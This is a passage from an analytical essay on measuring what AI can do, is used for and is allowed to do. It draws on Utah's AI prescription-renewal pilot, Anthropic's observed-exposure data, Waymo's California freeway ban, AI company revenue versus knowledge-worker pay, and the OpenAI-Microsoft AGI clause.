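In March 2026 Anthropic compared these ratings with records of how people use its Claude models. It thought the rating for drug refills was correct but had not observed Claude doing the task. The reasons it gives for such gaps in general include the limits of the models, legal constraints, and the need for particular software or for a person to check the work.

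State and federal laws let only licensed medical professionals prescribe, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). That is the obvious explanation here, but the 2023 rating is about making a person faster, and a doctor who has an AI assistant draft a renewal and then signs it is still the one prescribing. Doctors might do this with another company's product or inside a clinic's own record system, where Anthropic would not see it.

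Anthropic's data were also a little old. They came from four earlier reports, the latest of which covered November 2025, two months before the Utah service opened. "Not observed" therefore applied only to Claude, and only up to that month. By the time Anthropic published the finding, another company's AI was already handling renewals.

### What Utah agreed to

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. One of them is Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, both sides signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and the office can extend it once by up to a year.

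The state promises not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct when the AI authorises a renewal, or against a doctor whose only role is to put their name on it. Patients can still sue.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against a national pharmacy database. The chatbot then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If the answers fit medical guidelines, the system approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

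*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, reports that the system can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

Doctors check less of the work as the trial goes on:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
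- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The system has to prove consistently safe in each phase before the next one begins. It is unclear how many cases the company will review in the middle phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it will check only 10%, which would be roughly 100 of the 1,000 patients instead of all of them.

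### What happened in the first months

Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. For every 100 requests, the results are roughly as follows.

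| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | It was right to do so | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | It was too cautious | 9 |

An agreement rate of 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. If so, the AI could hardly have scored much higher. The caution may also be deliberate, since TechTarget reports that the state called it "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

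But the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has asked for an independent evaluation. The sample is also small. The trial was still in its first phase after seven months, so the results probably cover fewer than 250 patients.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page on the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a doctor had approved every renewal, so this record reflects the AI and doctors working together. Even if the AI alone had handled 250 renewals without a serious incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

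The results also suggest how much work doctors would still do in the last phase. If the AI kept passing 28% of requests to doctors and they checked 5–10% of the rest, they would see 32–35% of all requests. If it stopped passing on requests that doctors thought they didn't need to see, they would see about a quarter. A scorer who gave AI full credit for renewals would therefore credit it with some of the doctors' work, even under the loosest supervision Utah has agreed to.

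### Who decides whether it is allowed

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the state to suspend the trial immediately. The state refused on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good reply about the first phase, but the board was worried about what would follow it.

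The two sides also disagree about how hard the task is. Doctronic's proposal describes most renewals as routine and points out that doctors often approve them without speaking to the patient. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that renewals are often more complex than they look. Both could be right, because doctors who approve renewals this way may be missing something. If so, an AI system could match doctors' usual practice without treating patients well.

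Utah's permission also depends on the federal government. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had asked for its approval. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. A scorer who marks this task as "allowed" is relying partly on the FDA's decision not to act, which the agency could reverse.

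Regulators have nevertheless allowed AI to do more medical work. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state's trials also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on. *IA vai poder examinar pacientes e prescrever medicamentos sem supervisão médica direta* (Neto, 2026) describes a one-year trial in which an AI system assesses acne and issues both first prescriptions and renewals. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

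The price of the task may already be changing. Doctronic charged $4 for an AI renewal when the service opened, compared with $39 for a visit with one of its doctors, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The visit covers more than a renewal, and the $4 can't reflect the cost of the AI alone while a doctor checks every case. But if patients switched from visits to AI renewals without renewing more often, the market value of the work would fall by about 90%. A measure using the new prices would then give the AI less credit just as Utah was giving it more freedom.

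### How Anthropic measures use

Utah has detailed records of one task. To cover the whole economy, Anthropic built a measure it calls "observed exposure", which estimates how much of each job people are already using Claude for. The calculation has four steps:

- Keep the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible.
- Count a task only if Claude's records show enough work-related use of it.
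- Give full weight to automated use, where Claude does the task with little human involvement, and half weight to use that assists a person.
- Average across the job, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

Suppose a clinic assistant does four tasks, and each feasible one has a rating of 1.

| Task | Share of time | Feasible | Use of Claude | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
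| Writing to patients | 40% | 40% | Assisted | 20% |
| Entering data | 20% | 20% | Automated | 20% |
| Handling drug refills | 25% | 25% | Too little to count | 0% |
| Taking blood | 15% | 0% | None | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 85% | | 40% |

The 45-point gap between 85% and 40% overstates how much work AI could take over but hasn't. Refills account for 25 of those points. The other 20 come from counting letters at half weight, though the assistant already writes them with Claude.

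Anthropic found that 94% of the work in computer and mathematical jobs was feasible for AI and 33% was covered. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry workers had 67%. 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no coverage.

Anthropic weighted occupations by their number of workers rather than their total wages. The quarter of workers with the highest exposure earned 47% more on average than those with none, so weighting by total wages would probably give higher coverage.

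### What the 33% leaves out, and what it adds

The half weight matters a lot for the 33% figure. If people in computing jobs used Claude for every feasible task, but always as an assistant, their score would be only 47%. A score of 33% means that the tasks with enough use to count take up between 33% of working time, if all the use is automated, and 66%, if all of it is assisted.

The 75% for programmers is more informative. Assisted use alone can't take a job above 50%, so a figure of 75% means that programmers' use of Claude is automated for the equivalent of at least half their working time.

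This doesn't mean that Claude does half of all programming, because a task with enough use to count is counted for the whole occupation, whether one programmer in fifty hands it over or all of them do. Observed exposure can therefore greatly overstate diffusion. It can also understate diffusion, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own products. A programmer who uses OpenAI's models all day adds nothing to the score. We can't tell which error is larger without records from the other companies.

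Observed exposure also counts use regardless of whether the result is good. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by weighting each task by how often Claude succeeds at it, as well as by its importance in the job. It finds that this changes the ranking of jobs, and that Claude is less likely to succeed at tasks that would take a person longer. However, Claude itself judges whether a conversation succeeded, and it can more easily check whether code runs than whether a manager was right to follow its advice.

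Despite these faults, the measure is slightly correlated with the US government's job forecasts. For each extra 10 points of observed exposure, an occupation's forecast growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. Anthropic found no such link for the feasibility ratings alone. Both the measure and the forecasts could be wrong, but the link suggests that data on actual use contain information that the ratings lack.

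### What "94% feasible" means

The 94% figure for computing work is based on whether AI could double a person's speed, not whether it could do the work without people. If AI doubled the speed of 94% of a job and did nothing for the other 6%, the worker would still need 53% of the original hours (0.94 ÷ 2 + 0.06). A team of 100 could then do the same work with 53 people, whereas it would need only six if AI could do 94% of the work alone.

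The ratings may also be too low for current AI, because they describe language models as of early 2023, which could not work on a project for hours or operate other software as current agents do. About 3% of Claude's recorded use is for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated 0. A rating of early chatbots can't set an upper bound for models released three years later, although Anthropic has called theoretical exposure an upper bound on what is possible. The 94% may be too low for work that AI can now speed up, even if it is too high for work that AI can do alone.

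Some judgements about what AI is able to do may unintentionally include what it is allowed to do. Anthropic lists representing clients in court, alongside pruning trees, as work "beyond AI's reach". Pruning requires a robot that can climb or reach, whereas representing a client requires a licence, which no improvement in a model will provide. If the law is part of the reason for a low score on court work, it lowers both the "able" and "used" figures, and the gap between them understates legal barriers.

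### Asking people how much AI could do

A simpler approach is to ask workers. In a survey launched in April 2026 and reported in June, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. It linked about 9,700 replies to the respondents' Claude usage records. On average, their estimates were higher than the observed exposure for their occupation but lower than the feasibility ratings. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

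The definitions should lead us to expect roughly this order, even if all three figures are accurate. People can believe that AI could do a task without giving it to AI, so the survey should give a higher figure than a measure of use. It should give a lower figure than the ratings because doing a task alone is harder for AI than doubling a person's speed at it.

Another explanation, Anthropic suggests, is that the survey reached people who use AI more than their colleagues do. Computing workers made up about 30% of the sample, compared with 4% of US employment. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five recorded sessions, so even within one occupation, the respondents were probably enthusiasts.

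People who handed over whole tasks more often also thought AI could do more of their work. They may have learned this from experience, or they may have delegated more because they already believed it. People with at least 15 years' experience gave a figure about 10 points lower than people in their first year. Many of the experienced people mentioned judgement and knowledge of context, which newcomers might not realise they need. But newcomers also do different tasks, so both groups could be right about their own work.

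None of these people had to show that the AI's work would pass. A blind test such as GDPval is better evidence of capability, although it covers far fewer tasks.

### When use spreads and the average wage falls

Anthropic also estimates what people would earn for the work Claude does, by matching each conversation to a task in O*NET and taking the average hourly wage of US workers who do that task. This figure fell from $49.30 to $47.90 between November 2025 and February 2026 on Claude.ai, the version for ordinary users, according to another Anthropic report from March 2026.

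Claude had not become less capable, but its user base had grown, and newer users asked more about sports results, the weather and home repairs. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. Early users of a technology tend to have a specific and valuable use for it, such as programming, while later users bring a wider range of tasks.

The invented town from the first section has the same pattern. If people there use AI for all bookkeeping and legal work, the 150 workers whose jobs it covers earn about $87,000 on average, and economic coverage, scored on use, is 65%. If people then use it for all the cooking too, coverage rises to 100%, but the average pay of the covered workers falls to about $57,000. The average falls whenever newly covered work pays less than the average for the work already covered, but at fixed wages, adding any paid work raises the total value covered.

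Some of the fall in the average wage on Claude.ai came from programming moving to Anthropic's programming interface, which lets other software call the model directly. The average wage on the interface rose. If coding pays more than the average task on both services, this move would lower the average on Claude.ai and raise it on the interface, even if the total work done stayed the same. A forecaster who watched only one service could mistake the move for a change in the value of AI's work.

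These wages are also only loosely related to how much Claude does. Anthropic found that conversations about better-paid work tend to use more computing. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and Claude reads and writes roughly 2.5 times as much text in conversations about the managers' tasks. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and Claude reads and writes about a twentieth as much text in conversations about the pharmacists' tasks. If conversations were valued by the hourly wage, a short question about a drug would count for nearly three times as much as a long statistical job.

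### Waymo's freeway ban

Utah partly legalized AI prescription renewals before AI had done many of them. In California, Waymo's driverless cars were already carrying passengers on freeways when the state withdrew its permission.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the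 ban covers driverless testing as well as paid rides.

Suppose passengers in a California city spend $60 million a year on trips that use only city streets and $40 million on trips that use a freeway. If driverless cars had permission for both on 10 November but only for city streets the next day, their permitted coverage would have fallen from 100% to 60%, even though the cars were the same.

Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market, although the order applied only in California. A scorer would therefore have to record freeway driving in Phoenix as allowed but not used, and in California as neither allowed nor used.

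The DMV imposed the bar because of driving errors that it found had recurred despite earlier corrections, so the bar reflects a limit on what the cars can do as well as on what they are allowed to do. It will remain until Waymo fixes the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions near the construction site. That matters when judging how much harm the errors did, but a car that can't recognise a closed road has still failed at part of the job.

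A rule is evidence about capability only if better performance would have changed it. California's DMV barred the cars because of what they did, so better performance would have changed that decision. The laws that allow only licensed people to prescribe, and that probably help keep up their pay, are over a century old, so they can't be evidence about a chatbot. Utah's phases are more like California's ban. If doctors stop reviewing each renewal in advance, it should be because the AI's decisions were good enough, although pressure from the company or from doctors could also affect the timing.

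Even a rule that responds to performance is a crude measure of it. The cars had the same weakness on 10 November, when the state still let them use freeways, so permission overstated their ability until the DMV acted. The ban could now understate it, because it also covers ordinary freeway driving the cars did without trouble. The DMV's announcement also didn't compare Waymo's errors per mile with those of human drivers, who sometimes drive into closed lanes too. The incidents are good evidence of a particular fault, but they don't show whether the cars drive better or worse than people overall.

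The table gives scores for both tasks. Freeway driving has two rows because its scores for use and permission changed within days, while its score for ability did not.

| Task | Able | Used | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing routine prescriptions in Utah, mid-2026 | Mostly, in a small trial judged by the company's doctors | Very little | Only if a doctor approves each one |
| Driving on California freeways, early November 2026 | Mostly, but not reliably around construction closures | Yes | Yes |
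| Driving on California freeways, after 11 November 2026 | Mostly, but not reliably around construction closures | No | No |

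## AI company revenue as a test of capability

Revenue looks like a much simpler test of what AI can do than single tasks such as prescription renewals and freeway driving, which take detailed records to score. Customers buy AI for all kinds of work, so anyone can look up total revenue without listing tasks or choosing weights. If AI could do most office work, the companies that sell it should be earning far more than they are.

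### The argument from low revenue

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes this case in roughly five steps:

1. Knowledge workers, who do mental rather than physical work, earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.
2. AI as capable as these workers would be easier for a firm to take on than a new employee.
3. Firms take on new employees all the time, so they would quickly spend trillions of dollars a year on such AI.
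4. AI companies earn only a tiny fraction of that.
5. Current AI is therefore nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers.

The second step matters most because it is meant to rule out slow adoption as an explanation. Patel points out that an AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up the skills of the other AI workers there. Hiring a person is also risky because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas a firm that is happy with one copy of an AI worker can start another and know what it is getting.

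Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes on the claim that new technologies take a long time to enter the economy. Byrnes asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants enter it immediately, and adds that "AGI will be able to do those things too". Patel calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for not admitting that the models aren't good enough.

Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and that it is impractical to build a training programme for every small task, whereas a person needs only a few corrections from a colleague.

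### The size of the gap

Patel overstates the gap between AI companies' revenue and knowledge workers' pay. Patel puts the pay at "tens of trillions" of dollars and the revenue four orders of magnitude lower, or one ten-thousandth as much. "Tens of trillions" means at least $20 trillion, which is plausible, since the Open Philanthropy report's figures imply about $50 trillion for all pay worldwide. One ten-thousandth of $20 trillion is $2 billion, and AI companies were already earning much more than that.

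*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI article, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The growth rates it gives for 2024 and 2025 imply that they were earning about $2.5 billion a year at the end of 2023. For October 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion, and *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's at $50 billion, for a total of $131 billion.

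| Date | Combined revenue, per year | $20 trillion in pay is larger by | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about $2.5 billion | 8,000 times | 3.9 |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 670 times | 2.8 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 190 times | 2.3 |
| October 2026 | $131 billion | 150 times | 2.2 |

Patel's figure of four orders of magnitude was about right two years before he wrote. For it to be right in December 2025, knowledge workers would have had to earn around $300 trillion, about three times world GDP.

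The mistake doesn't overturn his conclusion, because even the October figure is less than 1% of knowledge workers' pay. It matters more for predicting when the gap might close. If revenue tripled every year, a 10,000-fold gap would take more than eight years to close, and a 150-fold gap would take less than five. In a similar calculation, You and Bye find that tripling would bring AI revenue to the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it shows how unusual the current growth is.

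Patel measures the gap from the tens of trillions of dollars that workers earn, but he also says that firms would spend "trillions" on AI at the level of AGI. If the target is $2 trillion, the gap was about 67-fold at the start of 2026 and is about 15-fold now. In the same essay, he expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was already approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026.

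### What the revenue figures count

The $81 billion is a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Ehsan explains how Anthropic calculates it:

run rate = 13 × usage fees over the past 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

A growing company's run rate is higher than its actual revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the three months to September 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. One busy month can push the run rate up. Anthropic also warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

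The two companies also count sales differently. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills reports that news outlets, including her own, had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion in September because investors had wanted a figure calculated by Anthropic's method. Using that figure would raise the combined total for October from $131 billion to $151 billion without any additional sales.

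These problems are small next to a 150-fold gap, but they would matter to someone using revenue to judge which company had the better models.

### Whether adoption is just slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even a powerful technology spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change. Someone has to turn it into products, workers have to learn to use them, and firms have to rearrange their work. They cite electricity as a precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories.

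Byrnes's comparison of AI systems to new employees is a good answer to this. A firm doesn't redesign itself for a new employee, because the employee adapts to the firm. If AI systems can't be useful until the firm adapts to them, they lack an ability that ordinary workers have.

The comparison works less well for legal barriers. A surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to repeat years of training before operating there, however skilled they are. But legal barriers can't explain much of the gap. If the law kept AI out of half of all knowledge work, pay for the other half would still be about 75 times AI revenue. To explain the whole gap, rules would have to keep AI out of more than 99% of the work, but firms are generally free to use AI to write code, reports and advertisements.

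A lack of suitable products probably explains more. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 surge in revenue may have come from coding agents passing a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Programmers will pay much more for a model in software that lets it edit files and run programs than for the same model in a chat window. If accountants and architects are still waiting for equally good software, AI companies could earn more from them without improving their models. Anthropic's data on observed exposure also show that people use Claude for much less work than it could speed up.

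Patel could reply that a human accountant doesn't need engineers to spend a year building special software first. That is a fair argument that AI isn't yet like a human employee. But AI's need for this software means that revenue is low partly because the software hasn't been built, so we can't use the size of the gap to measure how far the models themselves fall short.

### Cheap work and low revenue

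Low revenue can also come from low prices. Patel himself expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, and notes that the three leaders take turns in first place every month or so. If competition pushes the price of AI work down towards the cost of computing, as in the small invented economy, revenue will reflect that cost rather than the wages the work used to earn.

On GDPval, GPT-5 cost 1/474 as much as professionals. If AI companies did all $20 trillion of knowledge work at that discount, they would earn about $42 billion a year. They already earn $131 billion, about three times as much, while doing only a small part of the work. Lower prices would lead customers to buy more, which would raise the $42 billion by an unknown amount. Still, the companies' current revenue can't by itself rule out AI that can do everything knowledge workers do.

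If AI matched knowledge workers but a shortage of computing limited it to 1% of their work, buyers would bid the price up towards human pay, and AI companies would earn up to $200 billion. Their current revenue is close to that, but they charge far less than human rates, at 76 cents for a task that costs $361 when a person does it.

But if a firm could get a $361 task done properly for 76 cents, it would have a strong incentive to stop paying people to do it, and most firms still pay them. GDPval suggests why, since checking GPT-5's work and redoing its failures raised the expected cost to $307. The wages that employers were still paying therefore support Patel's conclusion about the AI of late 2025 better than AI companies' low revenue does.

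This evidence also goes out of date quickly. By February 2026 the best model won or tied on 74% of GDPval's tasks. If a tie counts as a success and the costs of computing and checking stay the same, the expected cost falls to about $181, or half the human price. Firms would have a good reason to switch for the kinds of task that GDPval covers, and it would be harder to blame the limits of AI if some didn't.

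### What users gain beyond what they pay

Revenue also leaves out consumer surplus, which is what customers gain from a product beyond what they pay for it. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated this for generative AI by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. The average was $98. For about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, compared with about $7 billion that the leading companies earned from these products in the US in 2024.

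By this estimate, users gained about $14 for every dollar they spent. If the same ratio held for the $131 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic now earn, their products would be worth almost $2 trillion a year. The gap with knowledge workers' pay would then shrink from 150-fold to about tenfold.

That would be too generous to AI, because wages also leave out surplus. An accountant who earns $80,000 might save a firm $300,000. A fair comparison would add the surplus to both sides. The $98 also includes the value of uses unrelated to paid work, such as planning a holiday. And it is the value of having any generative AI at all. Someone who lost access to only one company's model could switch to another, so no company can charge most of its users anything close to $98 a month.

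The estimate is therefore good evidence that revenue understates how useful AI is to people, but much weaker evidence that AI can do their jobs.

### Systems that fall just short

Even if low revenue shows that AI is below human level, it doesn't show how far below. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and one mistake at any step spoils the result. If mistakes at different steps are unrelated, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job correctly 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. An employer might refuse to use AI at 95% but be eager to use it at 99%, so revenue from this job could stay near zero even when the system was close to good enough.

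Patel thinks that a few exceptional people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so AI that matches an average worker will earn less than its intelligence suggests. When AI matches the best people, he thinks its impact "might be quite explosive". But if he is right, we should expect low revenue both when human-level AI is decades away and when it is close.

Revenue also lags behind capability. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers haven't adopted them yet. They ask how much of the recent growth comes from wider adoption rather than better models, since growth from adoption should fade after a few years.

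Anthropic's growth shows why the effects of capability and diffusion on revenue are hard to separate. Its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. According to Ehsan, the number of customers paying $100,000 or more also grew about twelvefold, from just over 950 to more than 11,900. This matching growth suggests diffusion, but many of these customers may have started spending that much because newer models could do more of their work.

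In December 2025, Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expected AGI soon, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people who expected it later. His claim about usefulness now looks too pessimistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than quadrupled in the next ten months.

### What changed Patel's mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

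Patel leads with evidence from mathematics and AI research, not from sales. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. About a month before his essay, AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million reward each. Patel also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI. According to Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

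Revenue barely reflects AI models' progress in solving hard mathematical problems or in doing AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $1 million about every four minutes, so a $1 million prize for solving a problem that had defeated mathematicians for generations would make no visible difference to their revenue. Anthropic's use of Claude for its own research brings in no revenue, although it could be the use that does most to improve future models.

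It is less clear whether mathematics is a good guide to other work. Patel argues that AI research rewards the same strengths, such as persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields, and that AI companies mainly care about which methods work. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. This is a good reply for research that consists of well-defined experiments with measurable results, but it hardly applies to managing a team or advising a client, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was right.

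Patel still thinks current models have the weakness he described in 2025. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days after the new forecast, he says that their lack of basic learning abilities makes them less productive, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He changed his mind about how soon AI will improve, and low revenue was never good evidence about that.

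### The $100 billion definition of AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly went further than Patel and defined AGI in a contract in terms of money. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Under their partnership, it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a more precise definition than the one in OpenAI's Charter.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Some reports left out the word "ability", including heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, which describes AGI under the agreement as a model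 that breaks the $100 billion profit mark. The word matters because actual profits depend on use and permission as well as capability, while a claim about ability requires judging what a system could earn in circumstances that haven't happened.

The $100 billion was the amount OpenAI had promised its investors, not an estimate of what a general intelligence would earn. If OpenAI had promised half as much, its systems could have qualified as AGI with half the profit. The threshold is reasonable as a contract term, since it protects investors from losing the technology before they get their return, but it is a poor definition of AGI. Microsoft itself made a net profit of about $102 billion in the year to June 2025, mainly from ordinary software and cloud services.

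The threshold can also give different results for the same model. Suppose an AI company has $60 billion in yearly sales, spends $30 billion running its model, and is deciding whether to spend another $40 billion a year on training a better one.

| What happens | Sales | Running costs | Training costs | Yearly profit | Time to reach $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains a better model | $60 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion | −$10 billion | Never, at this rate |
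| It stops training | $60 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $30 billion | 3.3 years |
| It stops training, and a rival forces it to halve its prices | $30 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $0 | Never, at this rate |

If the test for AGI is actual profit, a company can pass it when it stops trying to build better AI, unless a competitor starts a price war. If the test is the ability to make a profit, someone has to decide whether to assume that the company keeps trying to build better AI, stops, or stops and then faces a price war.

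Microsoft could affect OpenAI's profits too, because it sold computing to OpenAI and took a share of its revenue. In their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, two and a half times the reported threshold. Charging more for computing would have lowered OpenAI's profits and let Microsoft keep its rights for longer.

Accounting rules leave even more room for argument. For the three months to September 2026, Ehsan reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, an "adjusted" operating income of $2.5 billion by the company's own definition, and a net loss of $23.3 billion. Most of the net loss came from changes in the value of financial instruments such as convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares. For the same reason, the headline of *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026),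 which puts that revenue beside a net loss of $80.7 billion, is a poor basis for judging Claude.

OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would gain from a delay. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too soon (Fortune, 2025).

That month OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified one (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft also kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI, so it had less to lose from a declaration.

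The panel changed who would decide, but may not have changed the definition of AGI they would apply. OpenAI's announcement doesn't define AGI, and Willison records that in February 2026 the companies said the definition in their contract was unchanged. An independent panel has no stake in the answer. But if the definition was still the reported $100 billion, the panel would have had to forecast prices, costs and competition, and expertise in AI would have helped with only part of that.

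In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying their payments to whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is now non-exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.
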